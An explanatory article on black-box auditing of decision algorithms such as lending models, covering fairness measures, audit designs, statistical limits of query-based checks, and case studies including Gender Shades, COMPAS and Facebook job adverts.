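# Auditing AI decision systems from outside, and how it compares with model watermarks, fingerprints and tampering checks

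## What is an outside audit of a decision algorithm?

In an outside audit of a decision algorithm, someone independent of the system's operator tests it, usually by sending it inputs and studying its outputs. A decision algorithm is software, often a model trained on past cases, that makes or shapes decisions about people, such as who gets a job interview, a loan or a welfare payment, or whose listing comes first in a search. The company or agency that runs the system is its provider, and the person or body that tests it is the auditor. An auditor has black-box access if they can send inputs and see outputs but cannot see the code, the model's internal numbers or the data behind it.

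The word "audit" also has wider uses. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), in which the British regulators for competition, finance, data protection and communications work together, divides audits into three kinds in *Auditing algorithms* (2022). A governance audit checks whether an organisation has the right policies and followed them. A technical audit examines the system's code, data and methods. An empirical audit measures what the system does from its inputs and outputs. Outside audits are nearly always empirical. The regulators note that an empirical audit can show that something is wrong with the outputs, but generally not why, or how to fix it.

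### A lender's model as a function

A lender might use a model to decide on personal loans. An applicant fills in a form with income, existing debts, years in the current job, age, postcode and the sum wanted, and the model returns "approve" or "refuse". Mathematically, the model is a function, a rule that assigns one output to every possible input. If X is the set of all forms that anyone could submit, 1 means "approve" and 0 means "refuse", then the model is h: X → {0, 1}. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) sets up the problem this way, as do many other studies of fairness audits.

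A query is one form together with the answer it gets, and the audit set is all the forms the auditor chooses to send. Suppose the model refuses a person who earns £30,000 and approves another whose form differs only in an income of £32,000. The auditor then knows that the answer flips somewhere between those two incomes, at least for people otherwise like these. Black-box access gives the auditor only a list of inputs and answers, plus whatever can be inferred from it. Some auditors check the list against one exactly stated rule, while others use it to build an imitation of the model and study that. *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law* (Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan, 2022) applies the same description to systems with richer outputs than yes or no, such as a flight search site that returns a ranked list.

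This picture is incomplete because a loan officer may review or overrule the model's recommendation, and a regulator, as the DRCF points out, cares about the whole process by which the applicant gets an answer. Providers also retrain their models, some weekly or even daily, so the function an auditor tested in March may not be the one that refuses people in April.

### From sealed machines to algorithm audits

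In 1956 the American mathematician Edward F. Moore examined what an experimenter can learn about an unknown automaton (an idealised machine with a finite number of internal states and a fixed rule for moving between them) by feeding it inputs and noting what comes out. Le Merrer and colleagues trace the black-box approach to algorithms back to this work. Moore proved that for any finite experiment on a machine, there are other machines "for which the original experiment would have had the same outcome". Fields (2012), in *Bell’s Theorem from Moore’s Theorem*, explains that the behaviour seen so far could be the complete rule of a small machine, or part of the rule of a larger one with states that the experiment never reached. An auditor can therefore establish by observation that a machine does certain things, but not that it does nothing else. Even if the lender's model gives a thousand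 even-handed answers, it could start to discriminate at application 1,001.

The term "audit" comes from the "audit studies" that economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. Social scientists have since used the method on employers, sending out equivalent CVs under names such as Emily and Lakisha and comparing the replies. In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) proposed similar tests for the algorithms of internet platforms. They saw one large difference, which is that a housing audit estimated how common discrimination was across many landlords, none of whom mattered individually, whereas an algorithm audit usually targets a single company, which can fight back.

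Sandvig and colleagues opened with the case of SABRE, the flight reservation system that American Airlines launched in 1960. American later used it to push its own flights to the top of travel agents' screens, even when they were longer and more expensive. The airline's president told Congress that this preferential display was the whole reason for building the system. In 1984 the US Civil Aeronautics Board ordered reservation systems to disclose their ranking criteria, and the weight of each, to anyone who asked. Thirty years later, Sandvig and colleagues thought internet platforms were unlikely to disclose as much unless compelled.

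Researchers have described five audit designs, which differ in how the auditor gets access to the system. The auditor can read the code, ask users what they saw or collect their records, scrape the system with a script that sends repeated requests, use sock puppets (programs that pose as users), or crowdsource the queries to paid or volunteer humans. Only reading the code examines the system's internals. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), which attempts to audit the social network X from a partial codebase, reports that the vast majority of empirical work has instead inferred behaviour from outputs.

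### What an auditor can reach

An auditor's access can fall anywhere between black-box access and full disclosure. Writers often divide this range into black-, grey- and white-box access, but they disagree about what "grey-box" means. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a grey-box investigator has logs, prompts and configuration from the deployed system but no access to the model's internals. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), grey-box access includes some of those internals. It is therefore safer to state what the auditor has access to than to rely on the label.

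An auditor who has only the public interface fills in the same web form as any customer. This tests the system that real applicants use, but it is slow, and each test application must appear to come from a plausible person.

A special audit interface is a channel that the lender opens for the auditor, typically an API (a connection through which one program queries another). The auditor can use it to submit thousands of invented applications without anybody taking out a loan. But the lender knows which queries come from the auditor and could answer them differently.

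Output records are logs of decisions the lender has already made. Unlike invented files, they show real applicants in their real proportions, but the auditor cannot change one line of a form and try again. Auditors can get such records without the lender's goodwill, because Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation lets people in the EU and the UK demand the data that an organisation holds on them. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), a study of Uber's pay and pricing, used data requested this way. Data-rights activists had already done the same in a project called Open SCHUFA, to look for bias in Germany's dominant credit score.

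With the model file, the auditor can run any number of applications through it on their own computer and inspect how the model weighs each entry. Code and training data show how the model was made, but both need interpretation. Sandvig and colleagues doubted that anyone would find discrimination just by reading code, because programmers don't write it in explicitly and the harm may appear only when the code runs on particular data. Even after Reddit published part of its ranking algorithm, expert programmers disagreed in public about what that part did.

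How much access an audit needs also depends on the stakes. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) suggests that testing an advanced AI model for dangerous abilities might require only black-box access and minimal information after a minor update, but grey-box access and substantial information after a significant jump in capability.

### Who does the auditing

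An auditor's access to a system depends largely on who the auditor is. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) pairs a company's own teams with white-box access, trusted third parties with grey-box access, and regulators with either. Outside researchers, civil society groups and users typically have black-box access.

Regulators are better placed because they have legal powers. According to the DRCF, Britain's competition authority can demand data and code from businesses, and the financial regulator, which would be the relevant one for a lender, can commission a report from a "skilled person". These powers do not always give regulators access to the system. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* treats the external regulator, brought in after something has gone wrong, as the typical black-box investigator, and Le Merrer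 and colleagues allow that an authority may have no special access and have to test the system as its users do.

A hired firm gets access because it is invited, but the provider it examines may also be paying it. People in the auditing industry told the DRCF they feared a "wild west" in which firms could enter the market without any assurance of quality.

Researchers and journalists usually audit without the company's invitation. One review cited by the DRCF counted 62 English-language algorithm audits by academics, and most audits by researchers went ahead without the company's data or code. Newspapers use similar methods. In 2021, the *Wall Street Journal* ran 100 automated accounts on TikTok to see what the app would recommend. People affected by an algorithm's decisions can also audit it by pooling the answers they received. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) lists a group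 of users, a state regulator and a consulting firm as possible auditors.

The EU's Digital Services Act recently created a kind of outside auditor called "vetted researchers", independent academics who can request data from very large platforms to study the risks those platforms pose (Terzis, Veale and Gaumann, 2024, *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*). The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 had no such category when Parliament passed it. Both laws concern online services such as social networks and search engines, so neither would help an outsider test a lender.

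### Why providers refuse access

The usual reason for keeping a decision algorithm secret is that the model is valuable property, and a rival lender would like to know how it picks out good risks. Vadlamani and colleagues observe that competition has made AI companies less open about their data and models. Companies also worry about security, because people who know exactly how a system works can game it. Reddit, though generally open, kept secret the code that protects its votes from automated manipulation, and a lender might fear that applicants would adjust their forms to just qualify. Disclosure can also harm privacy, since loan records and training data contain the incomes and debts of customers who never agreed to show them to a researcher. Finally, an audit may produce evidence of an offence, and Sandvig and colleagues thought it unlikely that a provider that breaks the law would freely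 say so.

Some of these reasons justify less than they seem to. Secrecy and gaming are much stronger arguments against publishing a model than against showing it to an expert who must keep it confidential, an arrangement the legal scholar Frank Pasquale has proposed. Privacy is far more a reason to withhold customer records and training data than to withhold answers to invented applications. Legal exposure may well be the strongest motive for refusing access, but it is no justification from the public's point of view. *Frontier AI Auditing* reported in January 2026 that outside access to the most advanced AI models was often limited to an API and still depended on the developer's discretion.

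### Putting a number on unfairness

A fairness audit needs a numerical measure of fairness. Common measures compare a protected group with everyone else. A protected group is made up of people who share a characteristic on which the law forbids discrimination, such as sex, ethnicity, disability or age. Researchers usually reduce the characteristic to two values. For example, *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) codes age as "above or below 40".

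In an example with invented figures, the auditor sends the lender 400 applications, half from group A and half from the protected group B. For now, we assume somebody knows which applicants would repay.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 200 | 200 |
| Approved | 120 | 90 |
| Would repay | 160 | 100 |
| Would repay, and approved | 112 | 70 |
| Would default | 40 | 100 |
| Would default, and approved | 8 | 20 |

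The *demographic parity gap* is the difference between the two approval rates: 120/200 − 90/200 = 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15, or 15 percentage points. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) computes it from the same kind of counts. The auditor sets a tolerance in advance, and the lender passes if the gap, in either direction, is within it. With a tolerance of 10 percentage points, this lender fails.

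The *four-fifths ratio* divides the lower approval rate by the higher, which here gives 0.45/0.60 = 0.75. By a rule of thumb from American hiring guidance, a ratio below four-fifths (0.80) is a warning sign, so the lender fails this test too. The two measures can disagree, and the ratio is stricter when approvals are rare. For example, a lender that approves 10% of one group and 7% of the other has a gap of only 3 points but a ratio of 0.70.

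An *error-rate gap* compares the model's mistakes across groups instead of its approvals. Among people who would repay, the lender approves 112 of 160 in one group and 70 of 100 in the other, which is 70% in both, so the gap is zero. Among people who would default, it approves 8 of 40 and 20 of 100, which is 20% in both. Researchers call the first equality "equal opportunity" and the two together "equalized odds". *P2NIA* (2025) lists both, along with demographic parity, among the most studied notions of group fairness.

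The same 400 answers fail two tests and pass a third, even though the arithmetic is correct. A defender of the lender will say that it treats equally creditworthy people equally. A critic will reply that the difference in repayment may come from past disadvantage, and that group B still gets fewer loans. Vadlamani and colleagues use the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, to show that the same data can support both sides when there is no agreed specification. Journalists found COMPAS unfair by one measure, and its developer defended it by another.

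Demographic parity is the most widely used measure in the research, partly because it is convenient. It can be measured without knowing true outcomes, as *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) notes when adopting it. This is important in lending, because nobody finds out whether the applicants a model refuses would have repaid the loan. The result does depend on who is in the audit set. *P2NIA* shows that if an auditor has a distorted picture of the real applicants, the measured gap can be biased in proportion to the distortion.

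### Three checks that use queries

An auditor can send a model inputs to test more than fairness. Le Merrer and colleagues also count a search for stolen models as a form of audit, because the procedure is the same and only the rule being tested changes.

A fairness audit tests whether the lender's answers favour one group over another. The auditor supplies a measure, a tolerance and an audit set, and uses them to judge how the system treats people.

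An ownership check tests whose model the lender is running. A firm that suspects the lender of copying its credit model sends the lender applications to which its own model gives unusual answers, and checks whether the lender's model gives the same ones. The unusual answers are a watermark if the firm planted them deliberately, and a fingerprint if the model already had them.

A tampering check tests whether the model in use still gives the same outputs as a recorded reference. The checker keeps a list of applications with their original outputs, resubmits the applications, and treats a mismatch as a sign that somebody has altered or replaced the model.

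## What can an auditor establish by queries alone?

A predicate audit checks a system's answers against a stated rule. A surrogate audit uses the answers to build an imitation of the system, called a surrogate. Le Merrer and colleagues, who drew this distinction, named the first "Bobby", after the constable who tours a district fining badly parked cars, and the second "Sherlock", after the detective who has to piece together a crime.

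### Checking a stated rule

A predicate is a statement about inputs and answers that is either true or false. Suppose a flight search site declares that it sorts flights by price, cheapest first. If f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on are the flights in the order shown, the declaration becomes

i ≤ j ⇒ cost(fᵢ) ≤ cost(fⱼ)

In words, a flight higher up the page never costs more than one further down. The audit is then a loop:

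1. The auditor picks a search, such as Paris to Rome on 3 March.
2. The auditor sends it to the site and records the list that comes back.
3. The auditor checks whether the rule holds for that list.
4. If it fails, the auditor stops and reports the search and its list. If it holds, the auditor picks another search, and continues until the searches or the budget run out.

If the site returns flights at £80, £95 and £90, the second and third break the rule and the auditor can stop. The site claimed that the rule always holds, so one counterexample establishes the breach, however many earlier lists followed the rule.

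Many audits fit this form. European law requires websites to get a visitor's consent before collecting non-essential data, and sites usually record that consent in a cookie. A program can therefore visit a site, click on nothing, and check whether a consent cookie appears anyway. A search for a model watermark is also a predicate audit.

A demographic parity test with a fixed tolerance is also a predicate, but no single answer can violate it on its own, because it concerns the whole set of answers. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* defines the test on the audit set, because the auditor typically doesn't know the true distribution of applicants. The verdict is exact for the applications the auditor sent but only an estimate for all other applications.

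Some rules can't be put in this form. A program can check "if the declared age is below 9, show no ads", but it can't check "if the declared age is below 9, recommend no shocking videos" until somebody defines "shocking", and people will dispute any definition.

A precise rule can also miss unfair treatment. Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, note that hiring tools generally produce a score and a person then chooses the cut-off. The employer could choose a cut-off at which men and women pass equally often even though the men who pass score higher. If recruiters then read the highest-scoring applications first, the women are still at a disadvantage. An auditor who sees only "pass" or "fail" will find equal pass rates and can't see that the men are ranked higher.

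### Studying an imitation

Now suppose the site says only that it sorts flights by "relevance". The auditor has no rule to check and must work out what the ranking depends on. A surrogate audit does this with a fixed number of queries. The auditor sends a search, records the ranking, and retrains a surrogate model on all the results so far. After the last query, the auditor analyses the surrogate on their own computer and can test it as often as they like without querying the site again.

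The surrogate here could be a formula that scores each flight on its price, duration, stopovers, departure time and airline, with weights chosen to reproduce the site's ranking. If the formula can't match that ranking without a large bonus for one airline, the auditor has reason to suspect the kind of favouritism that American Airlines built into SABRE.

Surrogates can be much simpler than the systems they imitate. In *Peeking Beneath the Hood of Uber* (2015), Chen, Mislove and Wilson tried to predict Uber's surge multiplier, the factor by which it raises fares at busy times, for the next five minutes. They fitted three linear regression models to measurements of supply, demand, waiting times and prices. LIME, a tool for explaining individual decisions, imitates a model only for inputs close to a single case. It makes random changes to that case, records the model's outputs, and fits a small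 linear model to them. This linear model may explain why a lender refused one applicant but be quite wrong about another.

The weakness of all such audits is that the auditor draws conclusions about one system by examining another. Le Merrer and colleagues write, "Every statement made on the surrogate is an assumption." Even a surrogate that agrees with the lender's model on 95% of applications can mislead. Suppose the applicants come equally from groups A and B. If all the errors fall in group B, the surrogate is wrong about 10% of that group. If those errors are also all in the same direction, the surrogate's parity gap differs from the true one by 10 percentage points, which is equal to the tolerance in the earlier lending example.

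The auditor may also mistake the cause of a site's preference. The site may reward punctuality, which the auditor didn't record, and the favoured airline may simply be punctual. An auditor who tries enough explanations will also find one that fits by luck. With 20 unrelated factors, each tested at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false finding is about 64%.

The auditor can check the finding on the real system by looking for searches in which the suspected airline and a rival offer nearly identical flights at the same price, and seeing which comes first. This turns the surrogate audit into a predicate audit, because the auditor now has a rule to test. The extra work is one reason surrogate audits need more human labour. They also need more queries, because an accurate imitation of the system requires many examples, while a predicate audit extracts only a yes or no.

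### What a clean run leaves open

A predicate audit that finds a violation is easier to interpret than one that finds nothing. Finding nothing would prove that the rule holds if the auditor had tried every possible input, but this is almost never feasible. With 200 levels of income, 100 levels of debt, 40 possible lengths of employment and 60 ages, the loan form can be filled in 48 million ways, even before counting postcode and the sum wanted. Image classifiers have vastly more possible inputs, and their auditors may be limited to a few hundred queries.

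What the auditor gets from a clean run is an upper limit on how common violations can be. Suppose the system breaks the rule for a share p of all inputs, and the auditor draws N inputs at random. The chance that every one of them comes back clean is (1 − p)ᴺ. If p were large, a clean run would be very unlikely, so the auditor can rule out large values of p. By the usual convention, the auditor rules out any value that would have produced a clean run less than 5% of the time. The limit is where

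(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/N.

Doctors know this result well. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting series of operations without complications. The paper gives the result for samples of more than 30.

After 300 clean queries, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the system breaks the rule for no more than 1% of inputs. For a lender with 100,000 applications a year, that could still mean up to 1,000 violations a year. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 clean queries. For 99% confidence, the auditor replaces the 3 with about 4.6, which raises the limit after 300 queries to roughly 1.5%.

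Le Merrer and colleagues describe the guarantee as a violation probability below 1/N, which is too optimistic for a 95% limit. If a system broke the rule for one input in 300, an auditor who sent 300 random queries would still see no violations about 37% of the time.

The limit of 3/N depends on how the auditor counts and draws the queries. The auditor can check the rule on all 1,225 pairs in a list of 50 flights, but the list still counts as one query. The pairs are not independent evidence because the same software sorted the whole list at once.

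Random sampling also makes it hard to find violations concentrated in one place. Suppose the lender's model breaks a rule only for applicants from one small town, who submit one in every 10,000 applications. An auditor with 300 random queries will miss this about 97% of the time. An auditor who already suspects the town can use all 300 queries there and would probably catch it at once. But if those 300 come back clean, the 1% limit applies only to that town. Auditors therefore have to choose between targeted queries, which are better at finding violations, and random ones, which are needed to put a limit on how common violations are overall. These figures hold only if the provider answers the auditor as it answers its customers, which a dishonest provider may not do.

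### How exact is a measured gap?

Sampling error affects fairness measurements too. Suppose an auditor draws 200 applicants at random from each of two groups, and the lender approves 100 from group A and 80 from group B. The approval rates are 50% and 40%, so the parity gap is 0.10. Another 400 applicants from the same population would have given a slightly different gap. The standard error measures how much the gap typically varies from one sample to the next. With n applicants in each group, it is

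√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ) = √( 0.25/200 + 0.24/200 ) ≈ 0.0495

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors (here 0.097) either side of the measured value, so it runs from about 0.003 to 0.197. The data are compatible with a lender that approves both groups at almost the same rate and with one that approves group B nearly 20 percentage points less often.

The four-fifths ratio is no more stable. Here it is 0.40/0.50 = 0.80, exactly the minimum needed to pass. If the lender had refused one more applicant from group B, the ratio would have been 0.79 and the lender would have failed. The 95% interval for the ratio, calculated with the standard log method, runs from about 0.64 to just under 1.

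More queries narrow the interval, but slowly. Because n is under a square root, halving the width takes four times as many queries.

| Applicants per group | Total queries | 95% interval around a gap of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | −0.094 to 0.294 |
| 200 | 400 | 0.003 to 0.197 |
| 800 | 1,600 | 0.051 to 0.149 |
| 3,200 | 6,400 | 0.076 to 0.124 |

This matters most when a lender is close to the tolerance. To tell a true gap of 12 points from a tolerance of 10, the auditor needs an interval of no more than 2 points either side, which takes about 4,700 applicants per group. With less data, somebody has to decide whether an unclear result counts for or against the lender. An auditor might flag the lender only if the whole interval lies above the tolerance. With 200 applicants per group, the measured gap would then have to reach nearly 20 points. Or the auditor might pass the lender only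 if the whole interval lies within the tolerance. With the same 200 applicants per group, almost any measured gap would then be too large. The choice between these rules isn't statistical, because it depends on whether it is worse to accuse a fair lender or to clear an unfair one.

Raghavan and Kim make a similar point about hiring with two imaginary firms. Both hire 30% of the men who apply and 20% of the women, so both have a ratio of 0.67, below the four-fifths threshold. One firm had 100 applicants of each sex and the other had 10. If the small firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, it would have fallen below the threshold for disadvantaging men instead. Raghavan and Kim rightly consider the disparity clearly more meaningful at the larger firm, but even there the 95% interval for the gap in hiring rates runs from about −0.02 to 0.22, so 100 applicants per group are too few to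 rule out equal rates at that level.

With very large samples, an auditor can make the opposite mistake and treat a trivial gap as important. Given enough data, almost any real system will show a statistically significant difference between groups. A significant result means the gap is probably real, but the auditor still has to judge whether it is large enough to matter. The amount of data an audit needs also depends on the approval rates. The term p(1 − p) is largest when p is one half, so a lender that approves about half its applicants needs the most queries for a given precision. If the rates in the example were 15% and 5%, the same 400 queries would put the gap between about 0.04 and 0.16.

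The American guidelines behind the four-fifths rule already allow for some of this. Under the text published by the EEOC (2024), the US agency that enforces laws against job discrimination, a ratio below four-fifths may not count as adverse impact when the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant. A ratio above four-fifths may count when the difference is both statistically and practically significant. In June 2026, the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of civil rights law. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent a proposal to rescind them to the White House for review. The National Law Review reported that the agency's agenda projected final action for November 2026.

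Auditors can sometimes use fewer queries by choosing them more carefully. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) presents BAFA, a method for auditing language models that score texts for qualities such as toxicity. BAFA starts with a fixed pool of texts, each with a group label and a correct answer. It chooses which texts to send next and uses the scores it receives to calculate an interval for the fairness measure. The pool still has to resemble the texts that the system handles in real use.

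### Real, synthetic and paired inputs

All these intervals describe the population the auditor drew the inputs from. If that population differs from the real applicants, a precise result can still be wrong about them.

Suppose the lender approves 80% of high earners and 20% of low earners in group B, and that half of the group's real applicants are high earners and half are low earners. The true approval rate is 50%, but an auditor who assumes that 60% are low earners will measure 44%. If the auditor has the right mix for group A, the measured parity gap will be off by the full 6 points. *P2NIA* describes this bias. Sending more queries, even 100,000, doesn't reduce it and only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong number.

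Real applications avoid this problem if the auditor can get a fair sample of them. This is easy for a flight search, because airport names and dates are public. It is harder for CVs, medical records and loan applications, because they belong to people who may not have agreed to their use, and the ones an auditor can find, such as CVs posted on the web, may not be typical.

Synthetic inputs are records that the auditor or a program makes up. They can be generated from real records so that they keep the overall patterns without exposing anybody. The framework in *Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2025) does this with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can affect the output. In experiments on several real datasets and models, the synthetic data retained the essential fairness properties of the originals.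 The method suits some measures better than others, and it suits conditional use accuracy equality poorly. In lending, that measure would compare how often the model's approvals and refusals turn out to be correct in each group.

Auditors can also invent records, which is how they usually train surrogates. This lets them explore parts of the input space that few real applicants occupy, but some of the records will be absurd, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job. The model's output for such a record may help an auditor understand the model, but it affects no one, so it should not count towards an estimate of how the lender treats people.

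In a matched-pair test, the auditor sends two forms that are identical except for the protected characteristic. Le Merrer and colleagues compare this to the tests that associations carry out at nightclub doors. If a model always gives the same answer to the same form, then one pair with different answers proves that the characteristic, or whatever the auditor changed to signal it, affected the decision. Comparing group averages gives less direct evidence of this.

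Pairs also give more precise results for the same number of queries. Suppose an auditor sends 200 pairs, and in 20 of them the lender approves the group A version and refuses the group B version, with no cases the other way round. The difference in approval rates is again 0.10, from 400 queries, but the 95% interval is about 0.058 to 0.142, less than half as wide as before. The interval is narrower because income, debts and everything else that varies between applicants cancel out within each pair.

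But the 0.10 now measures the effect of changing only the characteristic, and in real life other things differ along with it. A lender could ignore ethnicity but refuse everyone from certain postcodes, where 30% of group A's applicants and 60% of group B's live, and approve everyone else. Both forms in a matched pair have the same postcode, so every pair gets matching answers and the lender passes perfectly. Among its real applicants, it approves 70% of group A and 40% of group B.

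## How have outsiders tested real decision systems?

What an audit of a real system can find depends largely on the auditor's access. Some auditors could send any input they chose through a public interface. Others had only records of past decisions, or had to buy an advert and see who received it.

### Portraits sent to face-analysis services

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial services that label a photographed face as male or female. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese maker of Face++ sold these services through public APIs, so the researchers could submit photographs as any customer would.

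Only 22 (4.4%) of the 500 people in an existing US government benchmark were darker-skinned women, so Buolamwini and Gebru built their own audit set. They collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, all countries with many women in parliament. A dermatologist assigned each person's final skin type on a six-point medical scale, and the researchers grouped the three lightest types as "lighter" and the other three as "darker".

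In spring 2017 the services mislabelled these shares of the portraits:

| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| All portraits | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

A company that published only the first row could have advertised accuracy of about 90%. Chance can't explain the other rows. The set had about 270 darker-skinned women, so the 95% interval around IBM's 34.7% error rate runs from roughly 29% to 40%. This interval doesn't apply to ordinary use, because parliamentary portraits are not a random sample of the photographs that customers submit. Buolamwini and Gebru expected higher error rates on less carefully posed pictures.

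Poor photographs could also have explained the errors, since the portraits from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked at the South African members alone, who had consistent portraits and included both darker- and lighter-skinned people. The services still mislabelled 24% to 36% of the darker-skinned women, and no more than 6% of any other group. The test could not show what inside the models caused the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that the training data might have lacked certain face shapes or styles of dress and hair that go along with darker skin.

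The three companies received the paper, with all company names removed, in December 2017, about seven weeks before the press covered it. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). By then all three companies had released new versions, IBM after 66 days and the other two after about 190. The gap in error rates between the best- and worst-served groups had fallen from 20.8 to 1.5 percentage points at Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++ and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. The retest also covered Amazon and a smaller firm, Kairos, which the first study had not named. Amazon's service mislabelled 31.4% of the darker-skinned women and Kairos's mislabelled 22.5%, while neither made any errors on lighter-skinned men.

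Raji and Buolamwini concluded that naming companies publicly had pushed them to improve. The timing and the contrast with Amazon support this. But nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too. The named companies could also have tuned their models to this kind of portrait, because the first paper contained enough detail for anyone to rebuild the test set. IBM built its own version and reported a 3.5% error rate for darker-skinned women, while the retest found 17%. IBM had counted only answers in which its model was more than 99% confident.

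Amazon objected that the test covered face analysis, which guesses attributes such as gender, and not face recognition, which police use to match a face to an identity. The distinction is fair, but it was a weak defence because error rates in face recognition also varied by race. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms and found that, when comparing two photographs, many wrongly matched different people 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. In June 2020, during the protests against police racism, IBM left the face recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling the technology to American police. Two years later Microsoft announced that it would retire its gender-guessing feature.

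### Court records and the COMPAS dispute

ProPublica, an American non-profit newsroom, could not send queries to COMPAS, the reoffending tool mentioned earlier. Its reporters used Florida's public records law instead. For *Machine Bias* (2016), Angwin, Larson and colleagues obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County in 2013 and 2014 and looked up who was charged with a new crime within two years. Their published counts give these figures:

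| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Charged again, out of all defendants | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| Scored medium or high, out of those not charged again | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Scored low, out of those charged again | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Charged again, out of those scored medium or high | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

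ProPublica based its case on the two middle rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated higher risk, and white defendants who did reoffend were far more likely than Black ones to have been rated lower risk.

Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, responded by citing the last row of the table. A judge who sees a high score wants to know how likely the person is to reoffend, and that likelihood was about the same for both groups. Northpointe argued that the scores were therefore equally calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponds to the same rate of reoffending whatever the defendant's race.

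Both descriptions of the data were accurate, and mathematicians soon proved that the two standards generally can't hold together. The version in Chouldechova's *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) takes only a few lines. Suppose a share p of a group will reoffend, and the tool misses a share m of them. It then correctly flags p(1 − m) of the group. If a share v of all flagged people go on to reoffend, the wrongly flagged people must amount to p(1 − m) × (1 − v)/v. Dividing this by 1 − p, the share who won't reoffend, gives the rate f at which the tool flags people who are no risk:

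f = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

Suppose v is 0.60 and m is 0.35 in both groups, so flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in either group and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders in each. If 51% of one group reoffend and 39% of the other, f is 45% for the first group and 28% for the second. When v and m are equal across groups, f can also be equal only if the groups reoffend at the same rate, the tool never flags anyone wrongly, or it flags no reoffenders at all. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for numerical risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016).

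The lender in the first section's example has the opposite problem. Its error rates are equal for both groups, but 93% of the people it approves in group A would repay, against 78% in group B. An auditor who reports only one of these facts is choosing one measure of fairness over the other.

Better data would have changed some of the numbers in the argument between ProPublica and Northpointe, though no amount of extra data would have settled it. Barenstein found in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) that the reporters had applied the two-year cut-off only to people who were not charged again. The mistake inflated the overall reoffending rate by about a quarter. It changed the last row of the table considerably but had very little effect on the two middle rows, on which ProPublica relied. A deeper problem is that court records show charges rather than crimes. If police arrest Black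 people more readily for the same conduct, the first row exaggerates the difference between the groups, and a score that looks calibrated against arrests may not be calibrated against behaviour.

The practical consequences were modest. In July 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges keep using COMPAS in sentencing, provided they received written warnings, including that studies have questioned whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high-risk. The lasting effect was on research, where the Broward County records became a standard dataset for testing ideas about fairness.

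### Job adverts bought on Facebook

An auditor can also query a platform by paying it to run an advert, then checking the platform's report on what sort of people saw it. Global Witness did this with real job vacancies in *New evidence of Facebook's sexist algorithm* (2023). It asked Facebook to show each advert to the users most likely to click on the link, specified only that they be adults who lived in, or had recently been in, a given country, and left the rest to Facebook's software. Berty Bannor, a lawyer at the Dutch women's rights organisation Bureau Clara Wichmann, said in an October 2026 interview for Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* that the vacancies came from the job site Indeed and that the adverts used gender-neutral pictures and wording.

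Ekklesia, a British think tank, reported the results of the test, which covered France, Ireland, the Netherlands, India, South Africa and the UK. Men made up 90.9% of the audience for a mechanic advert, and women made up 78.6% of the audience for a preschool teacher advert. In the Netherlands, 97% of the people who saw a receptionist advert were women.

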